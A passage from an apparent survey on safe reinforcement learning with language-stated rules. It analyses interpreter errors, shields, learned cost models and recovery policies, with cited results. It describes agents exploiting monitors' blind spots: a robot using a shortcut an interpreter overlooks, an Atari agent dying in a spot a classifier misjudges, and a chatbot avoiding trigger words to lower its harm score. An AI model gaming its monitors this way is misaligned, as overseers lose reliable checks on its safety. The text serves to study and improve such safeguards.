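The theorems from earlier sections don't apply to language-specified systems, because they assume that the agent observes the true cost of its actions, perhaps with random noise that averages out over many episodes. If an interpreter always overlooks lava in shadow, more episodes only add more missed violations. The strongest theorems also apply only to problems with a limited number of states and actions, while these agents use neural networks. At best, a method such as PCPO keeps the interpreter's predicted cost within the budget.

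A training curve can replace the count of violations only if it shows true cost and covers every stage. The area under a curve of true cost per episode is the total cost, and dividing that total by the number of steps gives the cost rate that Ray and colleagues proposed in 2019. None of the papers on these systems reports this rate for all stages together. Doing so would have taken little extra work, because all the experiments ran in simulators, which can record every true violation without revealing it to the agent.

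## How an interpreter's errors become violations

An interpreter can score well on a test and still let the agent break its rule, because training changes which states the agent visits. The agent learns to avoid whatever the interpreter flags, so the remaining violations are increasingly ones the interpreter misses.

### The gap between predicted and true cost

If both costs are either 0 or 1, every step falls into one of four cases:

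| | True cost C | Predicted cost Ĉ | C − Ĉ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted step, not flagged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detected violation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Missed violation | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| False alarm | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The difference between the costs at any step is therefore M − F, where M is 1 for a missed violation, F is 1 for a false alarm, and both are otherwise 0. Discounting these differences, adding them up over an episode and averaging over the episodes that policy π produces gives the identity introduced earlier:

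J_C(π) = J_Ĉ(π) + J_M(π) − J_F(π)

where J_M and J_F are the expected numbers of missed violations and false alarms per episode. This is exact for any interpreter, but all four terms must refer to the same policy.

Suppose a training method kept predicted cost at zero from the first episode to the last. A false alarm has a predicted cost of 1, so there would be none, and the identity would reduce to J_C(π) = J_M(π). The total true cost of training would be

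J_M(π₁) + J_M(π₂) + … + J_M(π_K)

and nothing in the training method limits this sum.

When the budget is above zero, strong violation measured by true cost is also at most strong violation measured by predicted cost plus the total of missed violations. FlexDOME, for example, keeps strong violation nearly constant, as measured by the cost it observes. If it observed the interpreter's cost and the agent committed 0.2 missed violations per episode, the bound on true violation would still rise by 200 every 1,000 episodes. Limiting that increase would require limiting the misses for every policy the agent runs. A test on a fixed set of examples measures misses only for the behaviour that produced those examples.

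### From 98% recall to 0%

*Recall* is the share of real violations that the interpreter detects. *Precision* is the share of its flagged steps that are real violations.

Suppose the rule forbids 100 kinds of tile and the interpreter recognises 98 of them. A robot that moves at random steps on every kind equally often, ten forbidden steps per episode in all, so the interpreter's recall is 98%. The two kinds it overlooks happen to cover a shortcut to the key that is twelve tiles long. Training might then go like this:

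| | Steps on the 98 recognised kinds | Steps on the 2 overlooked kinds | Predicted cost | True cost | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random robot | 9.8 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 10 | 98% |
| Halfway through training | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| Converged robot | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0% |

The interpreter is the same in every row, but its recall falls because the robot stops making the mistakes that the interpreter can detect. Predicted cost falls throughout, while true cost falls at first and then rises above its starting level. An engineer who kept the policy with the lowest predicted cost would choose the least safe of the three.

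The robot can learn to use the shortcut without knowing about the error. It crosses once by chance, gets the key sooner and receives no penalty, so it becomes more likely to cross again. If the two overlooked kinds lay in a far corner with nothing to collect, the converged robot would have no reason to go there and might commit no violations. The harm from a missed violation therefore depends on the reward near it, which recall doesn't measure. Raising recall to 99% would leave one kind overlooked, and if that kind alone covered the shortcut, the robot would still commit twelve violations per episode.

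### Measured precision and recall

The interpreter built by Lou and colleagues has the same recall as the imaginary one. On a grid with randomly scattered hazards, they measured a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 89.8%. Without fine-tuning the text encoder on pairs of rules, recall was 86.6% and precision 87.4%. For every 1,000 real violations, these percentages correspond to roughly the following counts:

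| | Detected | Missed | False alarms | Total predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 866 | 134 | 125 | 991 |
| With fine-tuning | 980 | 20 | 111 | 1,091 |

Without fine-tuning, the predicted total is almost exactly right because misses and false alarms nearly cancel. Fine-tuning makes the total less accurate but removes most of the misses, so it is the better choice for preventing violations. Neither row shows how many violations the interpreter would miss on routes taken by an agent trained against it.

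Dong and colleagues report that TTCT, which interprets rules about whole trajectories, has a recall of 98.2%, a precision of 80.8% and an accuracy of 98%. These figures imply that only about 8% of the trajectory-rule pairs were violations, so an interpreter that never flagged anything would have been about 92% accurate. The test pairs came from the same random robot as the training pairs. Missed violations are unlikely to be the main reason agents trained with TTCT still broke their rules, since agents trained on the true cost did worse.

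False alarms enter the identity with a minus sign. If training holds predicted cost at the budget, each false alarm leaves less of the budget for real violations. That may be why some of Lou and colleagues' agents were safer than agents trained on the true cost. A false alarm on a risky but permitted action, such as walking along the edge of a cliff, keeps the agent away from real danger nearby, while one on a harmless action only reduces its reward. If the budget is zero and the agent meets it, no false alarms are left to offset the misses.

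### Policies that meet the learned limit and exceed the true one

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, tested what happens when a policy trains on a learned cost. Their cost models learned from comparisons instead of sentences. A simulated judge with access to the true cost labelled which of two trajectories was safer and whether each was within the limit. They set the learned limit to zero and trained policies with a Lagrange multiplier. On a task in which a robot presses buttons among obstacles, the results were:

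| Cost used in training | Accuracy of the cost model | Learned cost (limit 0) | True cost (limit 40) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | – | – | 38.25 | 8.96 |
| Standard ranking model | 82% | −0.51 | 50.78 | 9.01 |
| Li and colleagues' model | 80% | −0.12 | 37.51 | 8.73 |

The policy trained with the standard cost model met its learned limit but exceeded the true limit by about a quarter, even though that model was at least as accurate as the one that produced a safe policy. Policies trained with the standard model also exceeded the true limit on two other navigation tasks, with costs of 26.97 against a limit of 20 and 41.85 against a limit of 35.

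Li and colleagues attribute underestimated costs to a skewed cost distribution. A robot that has hit one obstacle often hits more, so a few trajectories have very high costs. A model that learns mainly to rank trajectories can order them correctly without learning how much worse the worst ones are, and it then underestimates the average cost. Li and colleagues' own model pushes the learned cost of unsafe trajectories further above the limit.

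A method called RLSF made the opposite error on the same task. It overestimated costs so badly that its policy had a true cost of 4.26, about a tenth of the limit, and a return of −2.01.

These results don't show whether training steered the policy towards situations whose cost the model underestimated, or whether the model would have underestimated any policy's cost. A further test suggests that changes in the policy's behaviour account for some of the error. On the navigation task with a limit of 20, the true cost was 22.70 when the cost model was trained only in advance, and 18.50 when the judge also labelled some new trajectories during policy training. On a second task, with a limit of 35, the true cost fell from 37.48 to 34.86, but that difference is smaller than the spread between runs.

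Fresh labels correct the model only after the agent has committed the violations they record. Guaranteeing a low rate of missed violations would also take many labels. If a person checks 3,000 steps by one policy and finds no missed violations, they can be 95% confident that the policy commits fewer than one per 1,000 steps. That still allows up to 0.2 missed violations per 200-step episode, and the next update produces a different policy. Repeating the check for each of the 2,500 updates in POLCO's policy training would take 7.5 million labels. Anyone who could collect that many could probably use them as the cost signal and do without the interpreter.

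Another possible correction is to set the Lagrange multiplier from the true cost, if someone can count the real violations after each episode. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, give an example in which this fails. An agent can choose a safe action with a reward of 0 or an unsafe one with a reward of 1 and a true cost of 1. The budget is zero, and the cost model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. The policy maximises reward minus λ times predicted cost, which is 1 for the unsafe action whatever the value of λ. Each violation raises λ, but the penalty stays at zero, so λ grows forever and the agent keeps choosing the unsafe action. In the example with 100 kinds of tile, a higher λ would make the 98 recognised kinds less attractive but would not make the shortcut any less so.

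The true count can still help when the cost model is wrong about the amount of cost but right about which actions are worse. Shmueli and Shperberg trained teams of agents mostly on episodes from a learned simulator, which predicted too little cost in 17 of 18 runs. In a StarCraft battle with eight soldiers on each side, where the cost counts lost soldiers, the shortfall was about a third. The component that predicts cost was off by less than 1% on stored episodes from that battle, so most of the shortfall probably came from wrong predictions of what would happen next.

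The team lost 2.05 soldiers per battle when the multiplier was set from the measured cost and 2.49 when it was set from the simulated cost. It won 95% of battles either way. With three runs each, the difference in losses is no larger than the spread between runs.

### Where the errors come from

A missed violation can have several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Source of error | Rule | Missed violation | False alarm |
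|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | "Do not step on lava" | The interpreter classifies lava in shadow as plain ground | It classifies an orange carpet as lava |
| Wrong threshold | "Do not touch water more than three times" | It extracts a limit of five and ignores the fourth touch | It extracts a limit of two and flags the third touch |
| Wrong history | "After you touch lava, don't step on grass" | It loses track of a touch 150 steps earlier | It flags grass that the robot crossed before the lava |
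| Ambiguous sentence | "Stay away from the lava" | The owner meant two squares, and it flags only the lava | The owner meant only the lava, and it flags two squares around it |
| Late judgement | "Do not hit the barrier" | None: it flags the collision at the moment of contact | None |

Learned cost models sometimes react to a surface feature that often accompanies violations instead of the violation itself. Safe RLHF, a 2024 method, trains a chatbot to be helpful while keeping a learned harm score under a limit. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to words such as "dangerous" and "unethical". In one example, a user asked how to get sensitive information from government databases. The cost model gave a score of 0.70 to a refusal that called the idea dangerous and unethical, and classified it as unsafe.

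They also used XSTest, a benchmark of 450 prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words. The cost model scored 0.07 on one set of replies and 0.32 on another, while human judges scored 0.89 and 0.92.

In a separate test on 1,000 replies, the Safe RLHF cost model passed only 94 as safe. Experts judged at least 714 of the 1,000 safe, so the model raised more than 600 false alarms. Pandit and colleagues built a replacement that passed 786 of the same replies, but experts judged 72 of those unsafe, compared with 8 of the 94 passed by the original. The replacement agreed with the experts far more often overall but missed nine times as many violations in this test. Pandit and colleagues also warn that a model like the original can miss harmful replies that avoid the words it reacts to. A chatbot trained against such a model could then lower its predicted cost by changing its vocabulary,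 without becoming safer.

A constrained agent tends to use its whole allowance, so training leads it to the limit, where an interpreter's error about that limit matters. Under Dong and colleagues' rule, the agent has 20 health points and loses 3 for each step on lava, so the seventh step is fatal. An interpreter that took the loss to be 2 points would allow nine steps.

The boundary between safe and unsafe can also be wrong when the rule contains no number. Pandit and colleagues trace part of Safe RLHF's false alarms to training on comparisons. Five replies produce ten comparisons but only five safe-or-unsafe labels, so a harmless reply can be judged unsafe because the others were even safer. Li and colleagues found the opposite error in a cost model trained in much the same way, so the training method alone doesn't determine whether costs are too high or too low.

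An interpreter that sees only the current observation can't tell whether a robot touched lava before stepping onto grass. In an example from Dong and colleagues, TTCT correctly ignored the robot's first step onto grass and flagged a second one after it had touched lava. As trajectories got longer, TTCT at first became better at distinguishing violations from permitted trajectories, then slightly worse. Dong and colleagues attribute the decline to long trajectories being harder to summarise. An agent might be able to exploit this weakness by waiting before it steps onto grass.

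Some errors occur because the rule is ambiguous. Rewriting the rule in simpler words helped Lou and colleagues' agent, but rewriting can't add a distance that the owner left out. A test may not reveal the problem either, because the people who label the examples have only the same sentence and may agree on a reading that the owner didn't intend. Pandit and colleagues had to choose a reading for their own labels, and they marked a reply as unsafe if it could help someone cause harm, whatever the user's purpose. A cost model can match those labels perfectly and still raise false alarms for an owner who wants the chatbot to answer a locksmith's questions.

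### A correct judgement that comes too late

If the interpreter flags a collision at the moment of contact, predicted and true cost are equal and recall is 100%, but the flag comes too late to prevent the collision. The agent can still learn from this signal, because a learned estimate of future cost gradually assigns some of the collision's cost to the moments before it, but it needs collisions to learn from. The identity can't reveal the delay because it compares only the costs, not whether the agent still had time to act.

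In a September 2026 driving study, Tetteh and Fleming found that CLIP's scores gave no early warning of collisions on a simulated race track. They measured the probability that a step shortly before a collision gets a higher score than other steps, so 0.5 is chance. Every result was below 0.5 for warning times from 1 to 40 steps, whereas counting the steps since the start of the episode gave 0.51 to 0.61. A weight computed from CLIP's scores reached 0.78 at recognising a collision already in progress on the same track, but they fitted and tested it on the same images.

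More accurate danger scores might not have helped much in this design. The method averaged the scores over all the episodes in a batch of 20,000 steps before it adjusted the Lagrange multiplier. Tetteh and Fleming point out that, even with a perfect detector, averaging would remove the information about when danger occurred.

The study's main safety gain was on MetaDrive's hard setting, where the share of episodes with more than four times the permitted cost fell from 31.6% without CLIP to 19.4% with it. Tetteh and Fleming didn't measure warning times there, so the drop isn't evidence that CLIP anticipated collisions. Some of the drop may have come from cars doing less, since 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% without it.

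On the race track, groups of trained policies that travelled farther also had higher average costs, with a correlation of 0.98 across six groups. Whether CLIP appeared safer also depended on the baseline. Agents with CLIP exceeded four times the permitted cost in 8.0% of test episodes, compared with 2.5% for agents without CLIP that had closely matched settings and 18.3% for another set with different settings. The matched group had only two runs, so these results can't establish whether CLIP made driving safer or more dangerous.

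## Blocking actions known to be unsafe

Constrained training penalizes the agent only after a violation, whereas a shield blocks unsafe actions before they reach the environment. If the shield classifies every action correctly, the robot never steps on lava, even when its policy is untrained and picks actions at random.

### How to build a shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield before training starts. One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out at all times. The agent controls the valve and has to learn to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

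1. An engineer writes the rule in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language that adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. "The tank never runs dry" becomes G(level > 0), where G means "at every step".
2. A program converts the formula into an *automaton*, a small machine that tracks whatever matters about the past, such as how long ago the valve last changed.
3. The engineer adds an abstract model of the environment, which lists what could happen next but needs no probabilities. For the tank, it contains the ranges of inflow and outflow and leaves out energy use.
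4. A program combines the automaton and the model into a game with 602 states, in which an opponent picks the flows and the agent picks the valve settings. It removes the states that break the rule, then every state from which the opponent can force the game into a removed one, until there are no more to remove. In the states that remain, the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the opponent does.
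5. During training, the shield blocks every action that could lead out of this safe set.

The finished shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The rule doesn't contain that number, but three seconds at 2 litres per second can add 6 litres, so a tank at 94 litres could reach its limit before the valve may close again. A check covering only the next second would let the agent open the valve at 97 litres.

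The guarantee doesn't depend on learning. The tank starts in the safe set, every state in the set has at least one action that keeps the tank inside it, and the shield allows only those actions, so the tank never leaves the set, whatever the agent chooses. A shield also has no budget to tune, so it can enforce the literal reading of "do not step on lava", which the primal-dual theorems don't cover. It can also enforce a ban on stepping on grass after lava, because the automaton records whether the robot has touched lava.

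The proof assumes that the model includes everything the real environment can do. If the pipe delivered 3 litres per second, the tank could overflow even with the shield on. The proof also assumes that the level reading is correct. Alshiekh and colleagues consider some model of this kind unavoidable. This agrees with the two-worlds argument, since the shield is safe from the first step because someone supplied the knowledge beforehand.

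In one experiment, a robot on a 9 by 9 grid had to visit coloured regions in order, without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. Computing the shield took 2 seconds for this task and 0.6 seconds for a 15 by 9 grid with a moving opponent. Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards, the penalty for violations. In a driving task, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed.

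These experiments confirm the proof but don't test its assumptions. The model of both grids was exact. In a submarine game, the agent learned from the screen, but the shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator.

The computation also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of the states and actions, as Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) note in *Safety Through Permissibility*. They let the user list unsafe actions by hand instead, which requires no model. But then the user has to work out that the valve must stay closed above 93 litres.

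### Shields that allow some risk

On slippery ground, almost any step near lava carries some risk, and a shield that allowed no risk could keep the robot far from the key. A *probabilistic shield* instead computes the probability of a violation after each action and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests shields with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 on a slippery grid with lava. Both shields allowed only a few violations during training. The unshielded agent learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept slipping into lava throughout training. The threshold limits the risk of a single decision, so it doesn't cap the total number of violations. An agent that took a 1% risk in each of 1,000 decisions would still commit about ten violations.

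*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that computes risks while the agent runs, rather than analysing every state in advance. The agent plays a two-player version of the game Snake and makes decisions only at crossings. While its snake moves along a corridor, the shield computes the risk of each exit from the next crossing over the following 15 steps. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second even in the worst case. An earlier method took about six hours to compute a complete shield for a similar game, and that shield looked only ten steps ahead.

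The tabular agent trained with this shield never lost a game to a collision during training. It won 96 of 100 test games, compared with 54 for an agent trained without one. But the shield can't detect a trap beyond its horizon, and computing time grows exponentially as the horizon gets longer.

Könighofer and colleagues also define a relative threshold. For example, the shield might block any exit more than twice as risky as the safest one. This always leaves at least one exit open, so if every exit is dangerous, the snake still takes a dangerous one.

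*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a model during training instead of requiring one in advance. The shield therefore offers much less protection at the start, when the model is based on little data. The agent may also have to try actions that the current shield would block, because otherwise it can't find out whether they are safe.

### What the agent learns from a blocked action

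If the robot proposes moving right and the shield makes it move up, the learning algorithm has to assign the resulting reward to one of the two moves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends learning from the action the robot actually took. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest giving the blocked action either a penalty or the same reward as its replacement. If both actions get the same reward, the robot has no reason to stop proposing forbidden actions. Even with the penalty, the final policy may propose some, so the shield has to stay on after training.

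Könighofer and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't. They trained a deep-learning agent with a reward that encouraged it to cut off the other snake. Some versions received a penalty of 100 for every blocked action. The table shows how many of 1,000 games each version won after training:

| Training | Shield off in the test | Shield on in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
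| Shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with penalty, threshold 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with penalty, threshold 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

With the shield off, the agent trained without one did best because it had learned from its own collisions. Penalties made up for only part of the difference. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that this is because the shield blocks a move several steps before the collision it could cause, which makes the danger harder to learn.

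An agent that keeps proposing forbidden actions does no harm as long as an exact shield stays on. If the shield is imperfect, each forbidden proposal could get through and cause a violation.

### Replacing the exact rule with an interpreter

If the owner supplies only a sentence, the shield can block any move that the interpreter predicts will have a cost of 1. Blocking still starts at the first step, before the agent has learned anything from penalties, but the proof now covers only the rule as the interpreter applies it. The interpreter also has to predict an action's cost before the robot takes it, so an interpreter that recognises a collision only on contact can't be used as a shield.

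Assume that 1% of the robot's proposed actions are forbidden. The interpreter misses 2% of those and raises false alarms on 5% of the permitted ones. For 10,000 proposals, the expected numbers are:

| | Forbidden actions | Permitted actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 98 | 495 | 593 |
| Let through | 2 | 9,405 | 9,407 |

The shield reduces the expected number of violations from 100 to 2. If the steps are independent, the chance of no violations is 0.9998^10,000, or about 14%. Raising that chance to 95% would require an interpreter that misses only about one in 2,000 forbidden actions.

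At the same rates, a run as long as POLCO's policy training would have about 5,000 violations. A 95% chance of having none would require missing at most one forbidden action in about five million.

Real steps aren't independent, because the agent can learn to return to lava that the interpreter overlooks. Penalties for blocked actions make the agent propose forbidden actions less often, but only for lava that the interpreter recognises. The figure of two violations is therefore a rough guide to early training, and the violation rate could later rise or fall.

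False alarms are much more common in this example. Only 98 of the 593 blocked actions were forbidden, about one in six. If every block carries a penalty, about five out of six penalties train the agent to avoid a harmless action.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) compares how missed interventions and false alarms affect learning when an intervention ends the episode and gives a reward of −1. If the system misses a fraction p of the necessary interventions, the average penalty shrinks to 1 − p, but the agent can still learn from it. A false alarm also keeps the agent from seeing what would have come later in the episode. Making the interpreter more cautious to prevent violations may therefore make the task harder to learn.

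False alarms can also leave the robot with no permitted action. If they were independent, they would block all four moves at once in only about six of every million steps. In a corridor with lava on both sides, where only two moves are safe, they would block both about once in 400 steps. Errors also tend to cluster, so a single shadow across the floor could cause false alarms in every direction.

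The backward computation can spread an interpreter's error from one square to others. Suppose an icy corridor always carries the robot to its far end. If the interpreter flags a harmless square there as unsafe, the computation removes the whole corridor from the safe set. The corridor wrongly stays in the set if the interpreter misses a lava square at that end.

An exact shield never blocks every action, because each state in its safe set has at least one safe action. An interpreter may flag every action, so the designer needs a fallback. The robot can wait, if waiting is safe, or ask a person, which takes time. The shield can also allow the least suspicious action, which keeps the robot moving but permits a violation if every flag was correct.

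### Translating sentences into temporal logic

A language model can translate a rule into a formula once, and ordinary software can then enforce it without an interpreter judging every step. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) does this for household robots controlled by GPT-4. The system translates each rule into temporal logic, combines the formulas into an automaton and blocks any action that would break a rule. It then gives GPT-4 the reason in words so that GPT-4 can propose another action.

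They tested the system in a simulator on 20 household tasks with one to five rules each. The navigation rules concerned only the order in which the robot visited rooms, while the household rules also covered objects. The table shows the percentage of runs without a violation:

| | Navigation rules | Household rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without the rules | 38% | 30% |
| GPT-4 with the rules in its prompt | 56% | 56% |
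| Shield with unchecked translations | 84% | 94% |
| Shield with expert-checked translations | 100% | 100% |

Even with unchecked translations, the shield prevented far more violations than putting the rules in the prompt. But mistranslated rules also interfered with the task. On the navigation rules, the success rate was 76% with unchecked translations and 98% with checked ones. On a real robot with up to ten rules, the shield with checked translations again had no violations, while only 34% of runs with the rules in the prompt were safe. That test covered just two tasks, each run twice for every set of rules.

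The 100% result shows that enforcement works when the steps before it are correct. The simulator supplied the true position and state of every object, and the robot test assumed correct translations and no mechanical failures. The robots also didn't learn by trial and error, so the experiment doesn't measure violations during training.

A translation error is more persistent than a random misreading of the camera, because it makes the shield enforce the wrong rule in every episode. A person can find the error before the robot moves, but this takes some skill. The hallway appears 13 times in the formula for "you can visit hallway at most three times", and the experts who checked such formulas knew temporal logic, unlike most robot owners.

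*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) reduces the amount of checking. It splits a translation into a series of questions for a language model and measures the uncertainty of each answer using *conformal prediction*, which produces a set of candidate answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the uncertainty is high, the system consults a second language model and, if necessary, the user. The guarantee applies to sentences like those used for calibration. It covers the formula but not whether the robot can recognise the objects that the formula mentions.

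Later systems still combine a learned component with exact checks. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) also uses temporal logic. In *RoboSafe* (2025), a vision-language model reasons about recent events and the current scene, and a Python program checks the resulting conditions before each action.

*MENTOR* (2026) applies the idea to language models that operate software, where the shield might block an attempt to book a train. A language model converts text from the task and the tools into labels, and a deterministic program uses these labels to decide whether to allow a tool call. The system can explain a block in words, although small models had difficulty following the advice. It can also change the probabilities of the agent's next words while the agent is writing the call, but neither this nor the explanation helps if the label is wrong.

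All these systems protect agents that already have a policy. Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* that fewer researchers have used language models to restrict an agent's actions in reinforcement learning. The results are therefore more informative about enforcing a translated rule than about how many violations such a shield would allow over millions of training steps.

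### Shields for uncertain perception

A correct formula is of little use if the robot mistakes lava for carpet. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use the detector's uncertainty directly instead of rounding it to yes or no. Their shield changes the policy as follows:

new π(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

P(safe | s, a) is the estimated probability that action a is safe, and P(safe | s) is its average over the actions the policy might choose. Suppose a car's detector estimates an 80% probability that an obstacle is ahead, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time. Accelerating is then safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If braking is certainly safe and the policy originally gave each action a probability of 50%, the probability of accelerating falls to about 22%.

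This shield makes dangerous actions less likely but doesn't rule them out. If all available actions are equally risky, it has no effect. The method therefore also penalises unsafe policies during training.

In three simple games, with detectors that were more than 99% accurate, agents with this shield committed 51% fewer violations over training than unshielded agents and 24.5% fewer than agents with a conventional shield, which rounded the detector's output. With perfect detectors, the reductions were almost the same, at 50% and 26%, so detector errors explain few of the remaining violations.

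In a racing game, the conventional shield caused 18% more violations than no shield, even with perfect detectors. The detectors located the grass, but the safety model left out the car's momentum, so an action that looked safe could still carry the car off the track.

In a game with moving hazards, looking three steps ahead instead of one reduced violations from 0.82 to 0.57 on a normalised scale. With four steps, a single evaluation took 27 seconds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) adds that writing an exact multi-step model can be cumbersome.

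*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) takes a stricter approach. The perception component returns a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and the shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. A robot that can't tell whether an orange square is lava or carpet would therefore stay off it. The paper illustrates the approach with a system that guides aeroplanes on taxiways.

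The probability applies to each observation. At 99%, the set could omit the true state in about 100 of 10,000 observations, although many of those errors would be harmless. A higher probability makes the sets larger and leaves fewer permitted actions, possibly none. An interpreter for language rules could use the same method, but its calibration examples would have to resemble what the robot sees, which changes as the policy learns.

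### Imitating a person who blocks actions

A person can also do the interpreter's job without writing the rule down. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry et al., 2017), a human watched an agent play Atari games for about four and a half hours and blocked catastrophic actions. A classifier learned to imitate these decisions and then took over the blocking. Its training data contained attempted violations but no completed ones, unlike the random trajectories used to train POLCO and TTCT.

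In Pong, the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was not allowed to shoot its own barriers. Shielded agents never broke either rule during training, while unshielded agents broke the rules more than 10,000 times in each game. Agents that received large penalties without blocking never completely stopped breaking the rules. In Pong, this was because further learning made the agent forget about the danger.

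Both rules were easy to recognise, and the agent could avoid a violation by changing course at the last moment. Road Runner was harder. The agent was not supposed to lose a life on the first level, but dying at the right moment let it repeat that level and earn more points. An early version of the classifier worked well until the agent had trained for about 16 million frames. The agent then learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it, and the classifier didn't classify that position as dangerous. The death rate rose almost to that of an unshielded agent.

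Saunders and colleagues first trained the classifier on 20,000 labelled frames. They then spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and retrained it, which reduced the average rate from 0.002 deaths per frame to 0.0001. That is 50 times lower than without a shield, but still about 100 deaths per million frames. Their Road Runner shield never blocked the action that the classifier rated least dangerous, so that the agent always had a move.

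They also estimated how much human work the method needs:

time = seconds per observation × observations per attempted violation × attempted violations needed

For Pong, supervision took about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted violation × 120 examples). Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a violation only about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days. For a game with hazards spread over many rooms, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year of supervision.

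Newer monitors still miss some violations. The monitor in *StepSafe* (2026) is meant to stop an agent just before an irreversible action. It did so in 59.1% of unsafe trajectories. In another 19.5%, it intervened too early, on an action unrelated to the harm or because of a false alarm. In the remaining 21% or so, it intervened too late or not at all. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a system for real robots that learns when to intervene and what to do instead while the robot's own policy is still learning. A person stays ready to take over because the system is still learning during the period when the robot is most likely to make mistakes.

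## Handing control to a recovery policy

A *recovery policy* is a separate policy that takes control when the risk of a violation looks too high. It is needed when blocking the next move isn't enough, as when a robot is already sliding towards lava and has to be steered away. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained a recovery policy on recorded violations, together with a *safety critic*, which estimates the chance of a future violation after an action. Unlike a shield computed in advance, this method doesn't require a formula for the rule or a model of the environment.

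### How Recovery RL works

The method separates two jobs. A *task policy* learns only to earn reward, while the recovery policy learns only to reduce risk.

1. Someone records the agent's steps in the environment, including some that break the rule. The records don't need to include any successful attempts at the task.
2. The safety critic and the recovery policy train on these records.
3. Task learning begins. At each step the task policy proposes an action, and the critic estimates its risk.
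4. If the estimate exceeds a threshold ε, the recovery policy chooses the action instead.
5. The critic and both policies keep learning from the new experience.

The critic estimates a discounted sum of future costs:

Q_risk(s, a) = E[ c₀ + γ_r c₁ + γ_r² c₂ + … ]

Here c is 1 in a state that breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and γ_r is a discount factor for risk. A violation ends the episode, so at most one term can be 1. For each recorded step from state s to state s′, the critic moves its estimate towards

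target = c + (1 − c) × γ_r × Q_risk(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the agent, including its recovery policy, would take in s′. The target is 1 in a violating state, γ_r one step earlier and γ_r² two steps earlier. Repeated updates therefore carry the warning back along the route.

In one simulated navigation task, γ_r was 0.8 and ε was 0.3. Five steps before an inevitable violation, an accurate critic would output 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, so the recovery policy would take over. Six steps before, the output would be 0.26 and the task policy would stay in control. A maze task used a γ_r of 0.5 and an ε of 0.15, which gives only two steps of warning. A higher γ_r gives earlier warnings, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if it was too high, the critic could hardly distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

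They built two kinds of recovery policy. One learns to pick the action with the lowest estimated risk. The other learns how the environment responds to actions and plans several steps ahead.

When the recovery policy overrides a move, the task policy learns from the move it proposed, as if that move had led to the result. The recovery policy in effect becomes part of the environment, so the task policy can learn that proposing a step onto lava gets it no closer to the key. When the researchers recorded the executed action for the task policy instead, the agent rarely completed the task. The critic and the recovery policy learn from the executed action.

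### Results in simulation and on a surgical robot

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared methods by their ratio of successes to violations throughout task learning. Across six simulated tasks, including mazes and lifting a block without toppling its neighbours, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. Competing methods with a safety critic had the same recorded data, so the advantage came from how Recovery RL used the critic.

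Recovery RL also includes a test on a real surgical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit, which had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Over three runs per method, Recovery RL's ratio of task successes to constraint violations was about three times that of the next best method.

The remaining violations had different causes. The table shows how often the recovery policy was already in control when one occurred:

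| Task | Recovery by lowest estimated risk | Recovery by planning |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 72% | 58% |
| Lifting a block | 95% | 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | not tested |

When the robot was lifting a block with no moving arm nearby, the critic nearly always detected the danger, but either too late or in a situation that the recovery policy couldn't handle. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a person when recovery is hard to learn, but that would not have helped the surgical robot, because its critic didn't trigger recovery before any of the violations.

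### Learned resets

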